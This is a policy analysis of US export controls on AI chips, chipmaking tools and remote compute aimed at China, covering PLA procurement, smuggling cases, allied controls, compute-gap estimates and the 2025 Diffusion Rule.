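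CSET found no orders for Chinese AI chips in the 2020 records, but that has changed. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), Sunny Cheung and Kai-shing Lau of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, studied PLA contracts for tools built on models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They report that one of the biggest went to a private firm in Shanxi whose computers run mainly on Huawei processors, including Ascend AI chips. The firm advertises its use of Chinese components.

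Cheung also told Reuters in October 2025 that the PLA was turning more often to contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters couldn't confirm this. But when Reuters reviewed patent applications filed over two years by academics at the National University of Defense Technology and seven other defence-linked universities, it found 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and only 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. Patents don't show when the inventors got their chips, so some of these A100s may well have arrived before the ban.

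The PLA's interest in DeepSeek is easier to establish, because DeepSeek publishes models that anyone can download and adapt. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. The CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick give examples of the intended uses in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One unit wanted DeepSeek to translate, draft documents and analyze flight paths. Another wanted it to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted it to work with a cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack".

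*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It found no major weapons systems among them. Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. However, the data come only from published documents, and a military is unlikely to publish requests for its most sensitive programmes. The findings will also be hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and the report does not cite individual documents.

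### Three ways a chip shortage could weaken an army

The controls could hinder the PLA most directly by leaving it short of chips for its own systems, but most of the documented projects need very few. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. A cyber unit wanted four servers of A100s that could run a password-cracking program. The largest contract in WireScreen's report is for a cluster of 474 computers, which the National University of Defense Technology bought for about $55 million. If each computer held eight AI chips, as many Nvidia servers do, the cluster would have about 3,800.

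A national ban can do little to keep quantities this small from the PLA, because a government that gives its military priority can find a few thousand chips from old stock, smugglers or its own factories. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, cites a report that Huawei would make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and 3,800 is about half of one per cent of that. The Chinese chips are slower, so using them would be less convenient and take the PLA more time. Bresnick also concedes that advanced chips aren't necessarily needed for many military uses of AI, particularly recognising objects in images. But he expects a shortage to matter more if the PLA moves from trials to using AI tools throughout the armed forces, since running large models for thousands of users takes far more hardware than testing one.

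A shortage could also weaken the commercial models that the PLA adapts. Commercial developers use chips in far larger numbers. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) reports that American officials were considering a cap that would still have let a single company buy tens of thousands of chips. Chinese developers have also depended heavily on foreign hardware. The Wire China cites research by Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, showing that more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips.

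The companies say the shortage hurts them. IFP's *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company's problem had never been money, but the bans on chip shipments. He has a reason to complain if he wants the bans lifted, but he also has reasons not to advertise his company's weakness. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) reports that DeepSeek and other firms were struggling to improve their models for lack of computing power.

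It is harder to say how much this shortage affects the military. While the controls were in force, DeepSeek produced the models that the PLA is now adopting. According to Cheung and Lau, military researchers like these models partly because they can run on less advanced Chinese processors. A weaker commercial model may still be good enough for translating documents, but it would be a greater handicap in work that needs the best available reasoning, such as planning an operation or finding flaws in an opponent's software.

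Weapons simulation is the remaining possibility and has the longest record. Engineers use powerful computers to study how air flows around a missile or how a nuclear warhead behaves. Small jobs need few chips. Reuters found that an institute at Northwestern Polytechnical had rented at least 24 A100s for 375,000 yuan to simulate structures and fluids. Large jobs need thousands of chips. An A100 can perform up to 19.5 trillion high-precision operations per second, according to Nvidia, so it would take about 5,100 of them to reach the 100 quadrillion at which BIS defines a supercomputer.

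A ban could make a machine of that size slower and more expensive to build, but it could hardly prevent one, because China has had other ways of building them for years. Its Sunway TaihuLight, the world's fastest supercomputer when it appeared in 2016, used Chinese processors. BIS also has narrower tools for this purpose, the supercomputer rule and the Entity List, though chips get past these too. The national supercomputing centre in Jinan has been on the list since 2021. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found that the centre had chosen a supplier that June for a batch of Nvidia graphics cards and desktop AI computers. The batch cost only $22,000, far too little for a supercomputer.

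### A few hundred chips and fifty thousand

A simple comparison shows where a national ban has its effect. Suppose a PLA laboratory wants 320 H100s, enough for forty servers, and a commercial company wants 50,000 for a training cluster. Both have to buy on the black market. The think tank CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, describes a smuggler who reportedly handled one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip including the servers. It also quotes a Chinese founder's guess that there were more than 100,000 H100s in China in 2024. Taking 100,000 as a round number gives these figures:

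| | Military project | Training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips needed | 320 | 50,000 |
| Cost at $50,000 a chip | $16 million | $2.5 billion |
| Smuggled orders of 2,400 chips | 0.13 | 21 |
| Share of 100,000 chips in the country | 0.3% | 50% |
| Share if only 10,000 were in the country | 3.2% | Impossible |

If better enforcement removed nine-tenths of the chips, the laboratory could still get what it wanted, but the company couldn't build its cluster. The laboratory couldn't make up for this by training a leading model itself, because a training run that takes 50,000 chips three months would take 320 chips about 39 years, even if no time were lost moving data.

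But the laboratory can adapt a model that someone else has trained. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* quotes the analyst Michael Deng, who thinks a single server with eight chips is enough to adapt a leading Chinese model for autonomous weapons or cyber operations. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school has rented two such H200 servers to adapt and further train AI models. If a company can build the cluster to train a model and then publishes it, the army gets most of the benefit for the price of a server or two. To deny the army a better model, Washington would have to stop the company from training or publishing one.

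Defending Nvidia's Chinese sales, its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, and the paper noted that the PLA's orders come nowhere near that. He called it "silly" to think that China's military relied on a small number of Nvidia chips when it had plenty of Chinese ones. He is probably right that no Chinese weapon depends on a few second-hand processors. But if advanced AI needs 100,000 chips, the big commercial sales Nvidia would like to make are the ones that matter most to the PLA's future.

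### Whether weapons need these chips

The best-known objection to the military case comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the American armed forces. RAND said in 2022 that most weapons systems don't use the advanced computing chips the administration wanted to control, according to ITIF's *Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness* (October 2023). ITIF allows for exceptions, such as the computers that model nuclear detonations.

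This is hard to dispute as a statement about weapons. BIS conceded part of it, and none of the procurement studies describes an A100 inside a missile. Defenders of the controls reply that their main worry was always the military's use of AI models, not chips in missiles. McFaul and Bresnick argue that commercial laboratories make China's most capable models and the PLA is deploying them, so slowing the laboratories will eventually slow the PLA.

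That argument depends on three claims. There is good evidence that a lack of chips holds back Chinese developers, and fair evidence that the PLA wants to use what they make. The third claim, that better models would make the PLA much more dangerous, is the weakest because it relies largely on what Chinese researchers say about their own work. A team at Xi'an Technological University, for instance, said its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but Reuters could not verify this. Cheung and Lau found military researchers who complained that one DeepSeek model sometimes gave unstable advice and assigned targets too aggressively. McFaul and Bresnick admit that they can't measure how much the PLA uses American chips, and Bresnick describes export controls as a way of buying time.

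None of this refutes the reply. Officials can reasonably act on a danger before they can measure it, and the PLA has said plainly enough that it wants AI in nearly every part of its work. But in making this reply, RAND's critics have moved from defending a limit on military hardware to defending a limit on China's commercial AI industry, on the ground that its products will end up in military hands.

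The chip controls partly pass the test of object. Advanced chips count as military potential in Bowie's sense, since the PLA seeks them and builds on the models that companies train with them. But the controls are very loosely targeted at that military use. They make the PLA spend more and wait perhaps a year longer for purchases it could usually make some other way, while the buyers who lose the most chips are companies whose customers are overwhelmingly civilian. A control limited to the military's own purchases would fit the object far better, but the record since 2015 suggests it wouldn't work.

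## Controls on chipmaking tools and memory, 2022 to 2024

A ban on selling AI chips to China only works while Chinese factories can't make equivalent chips. The October 2022 rule therefore also covered the machines, parts and skilled labour that a chip factory needs. Over the next two years, the US added controls on memory chips and persuaded or compelled other supplier countries to follow. These measures affect more civilian products than the chip thresholds do, because the same machines make processors for phones and cars. Yet some of the sharpest critics of the chip ban think only the tool controls worked.

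### How a factory makes an AI chip

Engineers use specialised software to lay out a chip's transistors, the billions of tiny switches that do the computing. The software also simulates the chip and turns the design into instructions for a factory. American companies lead this market, so BIS can restrict what they sell. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas describes a plan by the Chinese technology company Huawei to replace American components and software throughout its supply chain. He expects design software to be harder to replace than Android was, because Huawei built its phone operating system on open-source code and has little comparable to start from in chip design.

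The factory then prints the design onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer, in a step called lithography. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, by Kwang and Lee, explains the main methods. A deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machine uses light with a wavelength such as 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). An immersion DUV machine adds a thin layer of purified water under the lens, which allows smaller patterns. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres and prints the finest patterns in fewer steps. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never shipped one to China.

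After each exposure, etching tools cut the pattern into the material and deposition tools add a new film for the next layer. Chinese toolmakers have done best at these steps and are weak in lithography. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'*, firms such as Naura and AMEC now mass-produce world-class etching and deposition tools.

A factory without EUV can still make fine patterns by splitting one pattern into several coarser ones and exposing the wafer several times. An immersion machine prints chips of the 28-nanometre class in one exposure, and repeated exposures can take it to the 7-nanometre class. (These labels now describe generations of technology more than actual distances.) But each extra step takes time and can ruin chips, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. For example, if 99 per cent of chips survived each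 step, about 60 per cent would survive 50 steps and only 37 per cent 100 steps.

The finished processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory stacked beside it to supply data fast enough. Chipmaking machines need maintenance, and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that yields at Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped servicing their equipment. Unlike a ban on sales, a ban on servicing therefore affects machines China already owns.

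### How an American rule came to depend on allies

The United States began trying to limit Chinese chipmaking before it introduced its rules on AI. In 2018 it started pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling an EUV machine to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer, and the Dutch government blocked the sale in 2019. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) describes this as part of an effort to keep China technologically behind, which did not explicitly target China's AI industry until October 2022.

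The 2022 rule restricted supplies to any Chinese factory that made processors at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, or storage chips with at least 128 layers. American citizens and companies also needed a licence to support production of these chips, for example by repairing tools, even if every machine in the factory came from outside the United States.

The United States acted alone at first, which was risky. The analyst Emily Kilcrease warned in CNAS's *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) that foreign firms would have a strong incentive to sell China whatever American firms no longer could. She also pointed out that the United States was betting on damaging Chinese capabilities now instead of keeping its leverage for later. That bet makes little sense in arms control, where a government uses leverage to get the other side to accept limits.

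The Dutch and Japanese governments announced matching controls in March 2023. Japan began enforcing its licence requirement for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands followed in September. Chinese factories used the delay to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data cited in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025). Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan.

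The new controls also had gaps, partly for legal reasons. Allen and Goldston compare the powers of each government:

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control goods that no multilateral regime lists | Yes | Yes, used in 2023 | Yes, used in 2023 |
| Single out China for chip controls | Yes | No | No |
| Blacklist foreign companies | Yes, on broad grounds | Only through sanctions | Only for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
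| Stop citizens from helping China make advanced chips | Yes | No | No |
| License goods made abroad with national technology | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

Most allied governments built their export laws around multilateral regimes, where adding an item to the control list can take up to three years. The founding document of one such regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, rules out action against any particular state. The Dutch and Japanese rules therefore do not name China, though they were widely understood to target it.

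Japan's 2019 restrictions on selling certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea show why the last row of the table matters. Japanese companies moved production to their Korean subsidiaries and kept selling, and Japan had no foreign direct product rule to stop them.

Allen and Goldston don't think the law explains everything, since both governments found the powers they needed once they decided to act. Kilcrease (*Choking on Export Controls?*, 2025) considers the agreement a political success and attributes it to long technical consultations, a clear security case and the goodwill from joint sanctions on Russia. Supplier denial depends on the suppliers' consent, and Washington had won much of it.

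The United States put more pressure on its allies in the package of 2 December 2024. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List, restricted HBM and extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking tools containing any amount of American-origin circuitry. BIS counted chips made with American machines as American in origin, so Allen and Goldston conclude that practically every chip in the world qualified. South Korean firms selling tools or HBM from their own country came under American jurisdiction, but could be exempted if Seoul adopted equivalent controls. This arrangement let allies gain relief by restricting China but offered China no way to gain it.

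The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would go further. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), it would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers or face American jurisdiction over their machines. The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China* reports that a House committee approved a narrower version by 36 votes to 8. By late November the bill was attached to the Senate's defence bill, in a version that would also end servicing. The Dutch government rejected it, and People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling it "extremely unwise". People's Daily is the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper and has an interest in the dispute, but the Dutch objections are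 real. ASML earned about a third of its 2025 revenue in China.

### What Chinese factories can make

China produces AI chips in substantial numbers, though nobody outside the industry knows exactly how many. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 that year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company aims to make about 750,000 of a single model, the Ascend 950PR, in 2026, and expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. If output were nearly quadrupling, revenue would probably rise by more than the expected 60 per cent, so Lutnick's number may have been too low.

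It may have left out chips made in Taiwan. According to AI Frontiers, a shell company working with Huawei illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC before the supply ended in 2024. AI Frontiers considered that company a larger supplier to Huawei than China's own factories. Huawei could keep selling products based on those chips well after 2024, so its sales are a poor guide to what SMIC can manufacture.

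SMIC makes the 950PR without EUV, on a 7-nanometre-class process. It gets substantially fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does from comparable processes, though it publishes no yield figures for outsiders to check. It aims to increase its most advanced capacity fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Even so, Tom's Hardware expects Huawei's output to fall short of demand.

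Memory may limit production as much as SMIC does. In July 2025, most of the HBM in Huawei's AI products still came from abroad, bought or smuggled. China's main maker of working memory, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), cannot buy EUV machines and some other advanced tools. But CXMT and another memory maker have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, so a new sales ban would come late for them. Huawei is also designing its own memory. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of its Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed a shortage of components. The 950DT is the version with faster and larger memory, so HBM is a plausible cause, but Huawei reportedly did not name it.

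The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has moved the launch of its next chip, the 960DT, forward from late 2027 to the first quarter, and plans to link up to 100,000 chips in one cluster to make up for each chip's weakness. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, but leading Chinese laboratories still train their models largely on Nvidia chips.

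Progress in lithography is the hardest to judge. In July 2026 the news site *The Information*, citing two unnamed people, reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) adds that SMIC, CXMT and a third manufacturer were due to receive the first machines that year. It also notes that a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, more cautiously describes the next stage as limited commercial deployment.

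There are good reasons to be cautious about the July report. A lithography machine has to print accurately on wafer after wafer with few breakdowns, and a working prototype is little evidence that it can. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's most established lithography firm, reportedly introduced an immersion machine in 2023, but Tom's Hardware found no evidence that any factory had used it for mass production. At a trade fair in November 2026, SMEE showed a new generation of machines of the older "dry" type, according to *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. This doesn't refute the July report, since the company it describes may not be SMEE or may prefer secrecy. An analyst at the bank UBS compared China's position with ASML's in 2004 and expected mass production of immersion machines in two to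 five years.

EUV is further off. A Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed in October that China was developing an EUV machine but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). A Chinese start-up has exhibited an EUV light source with a claimed output of 15 watts, but it didn't switch the device on and expects to need three to five more years to commercialise it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Harithas had earlier reported that Huawei hoped for volume production with EUV by 2027.

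### The gap in total computing power

Harithas made one of the most detailed estimates of the gap by counting AI chips. Using shipment data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, he projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million and China 4.6 million. (He also gives 4.8 million for China, but the items he lists add up to 4.6 million.) He included the scaled-down chips Nvidia designed for China and Huawei's own chips, but not smuggled chips or computing power rented abroad.

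Epoch AI tried to measure computing power instead, and estimated that 72 per cent of the new supply between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), Epoch relied mainly on customs records and the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter, adds that Epoch also used production data.

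A Chinese research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum argued that the gap between US and Chinese AI investment is narrower than the capital budgets of large technology firms suggest. The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) gives the team's projections for 2026.

| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harithas, from SemiAnalysis data | AI chips held, projected for end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million |
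| Epoch AI, mainly from customs records | Share of new computing power, 2022 to June 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| China Finance 40 Forum team | Total AI spending, projected for 2026 | $840 billion | $220 billion |

The American lead is about three to one in chips and seven to one in computing power. The two figures cover different periods, but differences in chip performance also help explain the gap between them. By Epoch's estimate, China received 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power, so its average chip was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The estimate is probably less reliable for smuggled chips, whose Taiwanese export papers may name another country, and for chips packaged in China, which don't pass through Taiwanese customs.

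The gap is growing. The American share of new computing power was 60 to 63 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The controls are not the only cause, because American companies also spend about four times as much as Chinese ones and would have a large lead without the controls. The lower power of each Chinese chip is stronger evidence of the controls' effect.

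Harithas doubts that national chip totals matter much. He thinks China needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to keep up, and that it could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips. He expects leading models to require millions of chips by 2030, which would make matching them much harder.

### Who was right about the tools

In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, analyst James Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, argues that working with Japan and the Netherlands to block chipmaking tools "set China back years", while restricting chips only sped up China's efforts to build its own industry through subsidies and espionage. He would sell China chips but not the means to make them.

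His first claim has good support. AI Frontiers argues that with EUV machines SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. The exact ranking is guesswork, since it assumes that one blocked sale would have led to many more and that Beijing would have paid for them. But SMIC's poor yields on DUV machines are what one would expect from a factory that has to replace one exposure with several.

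The claim about chips is harder to assess. China set up its main chip investment fund in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" industrial plan in 2015, so neither began as a response to the chip ban. But the ban did shift demand toward Chinese chips. Chinese AI companies had preferred Nvidia, and once they couldn't count on it, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed large orders with Huawei. A guaranteed market helps a chipmaker pay for its next generation of chips. The tool controls limit how many of those orders Huawei can fill, so they partly offset the help that the chip ban gives it.

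Other papers are more skeptical of the controls. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the chip policy largely a failure "since day one" and warns about the cost to American firms. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, an early assessment, says it is only a hypothesis that the United States and its allies can significantly slow Chinese chipmaking. SMIC had recently surprised observers by using foreign equipment to make a 7-nanometre chip for a Huawei phone. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing power but notes that they didn't stop DeepSeek.

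Much of this disagreement arises because some assessments count chips, which makes the controls look successful, while others compare AI models, which makes them look much less so. In mid-2025, AI Frontiers saw no significant gap between American and Chinese models. More recently, Qian found in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year had consistently put Chinese models months behind. That lead is small for a sevenfold advantage in new computing power, but it may understate the controls' effect, because a shortage of chips also limits how many people can use a model.

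### When most of the output is civilian

SMIC's advanced factories make phone processors as well as AI chips, and most of the AI chips go to commercial companies. Restrictions on these factories could still be arms control, which can cover an industry if a small part of its output is dangerous enough. Supplier states restrict centrifuges that can enrich uranium for both power stations and bombs, even though nearly all enriched uranium ends up in civilian reactors.

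American law comes close to treating chips this way. BIS based its restriction on American engineers on a finding that helping China make advanced chips "could involve 'support' for" uses related to weapons of mass destruction. No allied government that Allen and Goldston surveyed accepts this reading, and it is strained. The Chinese army's own projects need few chips, so the better argument is about the commercial AI models it adapts, and that argument concerns the size of the whole industry.

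A state without uranium centrifuges can still buy reactor fuel, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it accepts inspections in return for civilian help. China, by contrast, lost access to both the best chips and the tools to make them, and accepting inspections would not restore either. Lewis's preferred policy of selling chips while withholding tools would be closer to non-proliferation, because Chinese hospitals and companies could use the chips without China gaining the ability to make them, though the army could use them too.

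The official aim makes it even harder to see the controls as arms control. In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China's position in AI and chip design, "No way are we going to let them catch up." When Qian recently asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

Tool controls are relatively easy to check, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a negotiated limit. An EUV machine can weigh 165 tons, and only ASML makes them. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) puts the number of advanced lithography machines running in China at about 350, and ASML's engineers visit them for maintenance. Servicing can also stop and restart, which would make it useful in a bargain. A permanent ban on servicing would give up that leverage and end the visits. Critics of the MATCH Act add that Chinese engineers might then take the machines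 apart and copy them.

### Chips and the risk of war over Taiwan

Arms control is supposed to make war less likely, and Taiwan is the most likely place for a war between the United States and China. Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips there, and a war would probably stop production, so some strategists have hoped that China's dependence on those factories would help deter it from attacking.

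Critics of the chip ban argue that it weakens this restraint. If China can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less when the factories stop. The United States would lose far more, because by Epoch's figures it has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022, nearly all of it packaged in Taiwan. A Chinese leader who saw AI as decisive might count the destruction of TSMC as a gain. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941, after the United States cut off its oil, is an unpleasant precedent.

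Defenders of the controls can reply that chips would be a small part of what China stood to lose in such a war. It would also risk military defeat, sanctions and the loss of much of its seaborne trade, and its claim to Taiwan is far older than the AI industry. The comparison with Japan is weak too, because a navy soon stops moving without oil, while an army can fight for years with the chips it has. China still depends on Taiwan for many ordinary chips that the controls don't cover. Dependence can restrain a country from attacking, but it can also give it a reason to seize the factories it needs, although it couldn't run them for long without foreign parts and engineers.

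Given these replies, the controls are unlikely to decide whether there is a war over Taiwan. They could still affect the risk, and might even raise it, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much weight it gives to chips. The critics' argument also applies mainly to the chip ban. Tool controls alone keep China dependent on foreign factories and so preserve its interest in Taiwan's safety, but only if Washington lets it buy their chips.

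## The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 and the remote-access rule of 2026

Controls on chips and tools stop goods from reaching China, but a Chinese company can still own or rent a data centre abroad. The US government has twice tried to close this gap by extending the controls to the rest of the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration decided to ration chips to most countries. The Trump administration dropped that plan, and in November 2026 it began requiring licences for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

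### How the 2025 rule rationed chips

BIS based its earlier chip rules on the assumption that even a few advanced chips were dangerous in the hands of the Chinese military. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, also addressed the risk from large numbers of chips anywhere in the world. BIS was concerned that a company with enough chips could train a leading AI model, and that the chips or the model might then reach China or a terrorist group. It therefore required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country, with looser requirements for countries it trusted more.

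Eighteen partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, kept nearly free access. Companies based there mainly had to certify that they wouldn't pass the chips on or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a leading model. China and the other countries under an American arms embargo stayed under the presumption of denial. Most countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, fell between these groups, and BIS limited how much computing power they could import. The limits were set in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in the 2023 rule, so dividing a limit by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

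| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country under ordinary licences, in total to the end of 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country, if its government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One trusted data-centre company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
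| The same company in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

A company could get around its country's cap by becoming a "validated end user". It had to accept security conditions and disclose any dealings with the governments or armed forces of embargoed countries. Several American agencies would review its application. Approved companies received the much larger allocation in the last two rows of the table, which BIS set to keep them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the largest training clusters. In 2022 Sullivan had rejected a "sliding scale" that kept competitors a couple of generations behind. BIS was now applying a similar scale to countries that weren't competitors, while China remained under a fixed limit.

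Companies from the United States and the eighteen partners could apply for a single authorisation to build almost anywhere. They had to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in these countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep half of theirs at home. The rule therefore limited where American companies could build, but not how much. Guaranteeing the United States a share of the industry's data centres is as easy to defend on economic grounds as on military ones.

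BIS also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine what it can do. Exporting the weights of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more would have required a licence, with a presumption of denial outside the favoured countries. A country could have reached that threshold within its cap. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a developer achieved 40 per cent of that rate, 50,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. BIS expected the leading companies to be using far larger clusters by the end of the decade.

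The control on model weights exempted models whose developers had published the weights, and any private model less capable than the best published one. Each advance by a developer of open models, including a Chinese one such as DeepSeek, would therefore have freed some American models from the control.

### The comparison with nuclear non-proliferation

The Diffusion Rule looks more like the Non-Proliferation Treaty than any earlier chip control does. Both give those who accept safeguards more of a technology with peaceful and dangerous uses. BIS also wanted time to study the risks of each generation of models and develop protections before the models spread, which is a reason to slow exports even to friendly countries. That aim has more to do with reducing danger than anything in the 2022 rule does.

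The biggest difference between the Diffusion Rule and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that states chose to join the treaty, whereas BIS wrote the rule's caps alone and could change them by publishing a notice. The treaty's nuclear powers promised to reduce their own arsenals, but the United States promised nothing about its own computing power. American officials would have checked compliance with the rule, rather than international inspectors as under the treaty. China is one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, but the rule placed it in the excluded group, and no assurance it could give would have moved it out.

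Because reactor fuel needs much less enrichment than bomb material, an inspector can measure which of the two a plant is making. Inspecting a chip, however, doesn't show whether it will serve a hospital or an army. BIS used the quantity of chips as a proxy for their use, which works better for leading AI models than for small military projects.

The safeguards also had a different purpose from nuclear ones. Nuclear inspectors mainly check whether the country they are inspecting is building a bomb, whereas American reviewers would mainly have checked whether the chips, or access to them, were going to China. The caps did restrain the buyers' own ambitions, but a government that gave security assurances was in effect joining an embargo against China.

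### Why BIS never enforced it

Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025. That month BIS, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The partners' anger is understandable, since the caps applied even to Poland and Portugal, both NATO members. The Diffusion Rule also limited what allies could buy for themselves, whereas CoCom's members had quarrelled over what they could sell.

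When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it became less clear whether an older licence requirement still applied. Since 2023, companies headquartered in China had needed a licence for advanced chips wherever they operated. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) explains that BIS had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations when it wrote the Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports questions over whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences.

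BIS waited more than a year, until 31 May 2026, to say that the requirement had applied all along. Even then, BIS (2026) told data-centre operators acting in good faith that they could keep using their chips "until further notice". This was a serious lapse for a control meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies, and it resulted from drafting and delay rather than smuggling.

### How much has leaked

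In the Diffusion Rule, BIS again cited purchases through foreign subsidiaries. Two larger cases became public afterwards and formed the background to the 2026 rule.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a founder of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, and two others with smuggling servers to China. Mint gives the alleged value as $2.5 billion. The indictment did not name the company, which said it was cooperating with investigators. The charges are allegations unless a court upholds them.

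Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed for Nvidia chips, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. The American government has reportedly wanted to put Megaspeed on a restricted list. None of this establishes how many chips, if any, reached China unlawfully.

The sums can be turned into rough numbers of chips, using the $50,000 a chip, servers included, that CNAS reported for one smuggled order:

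| Case | Reported value | Chips at $50,000 each | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling that journalists traced during the second Trump administration | About $1 billion | 20,000 | Press investigation |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion | 50,000 | Criminal charges |
| Megaspeed's purchases | $12 billion | 240,000 | Reported; the share that went to China is unknown |

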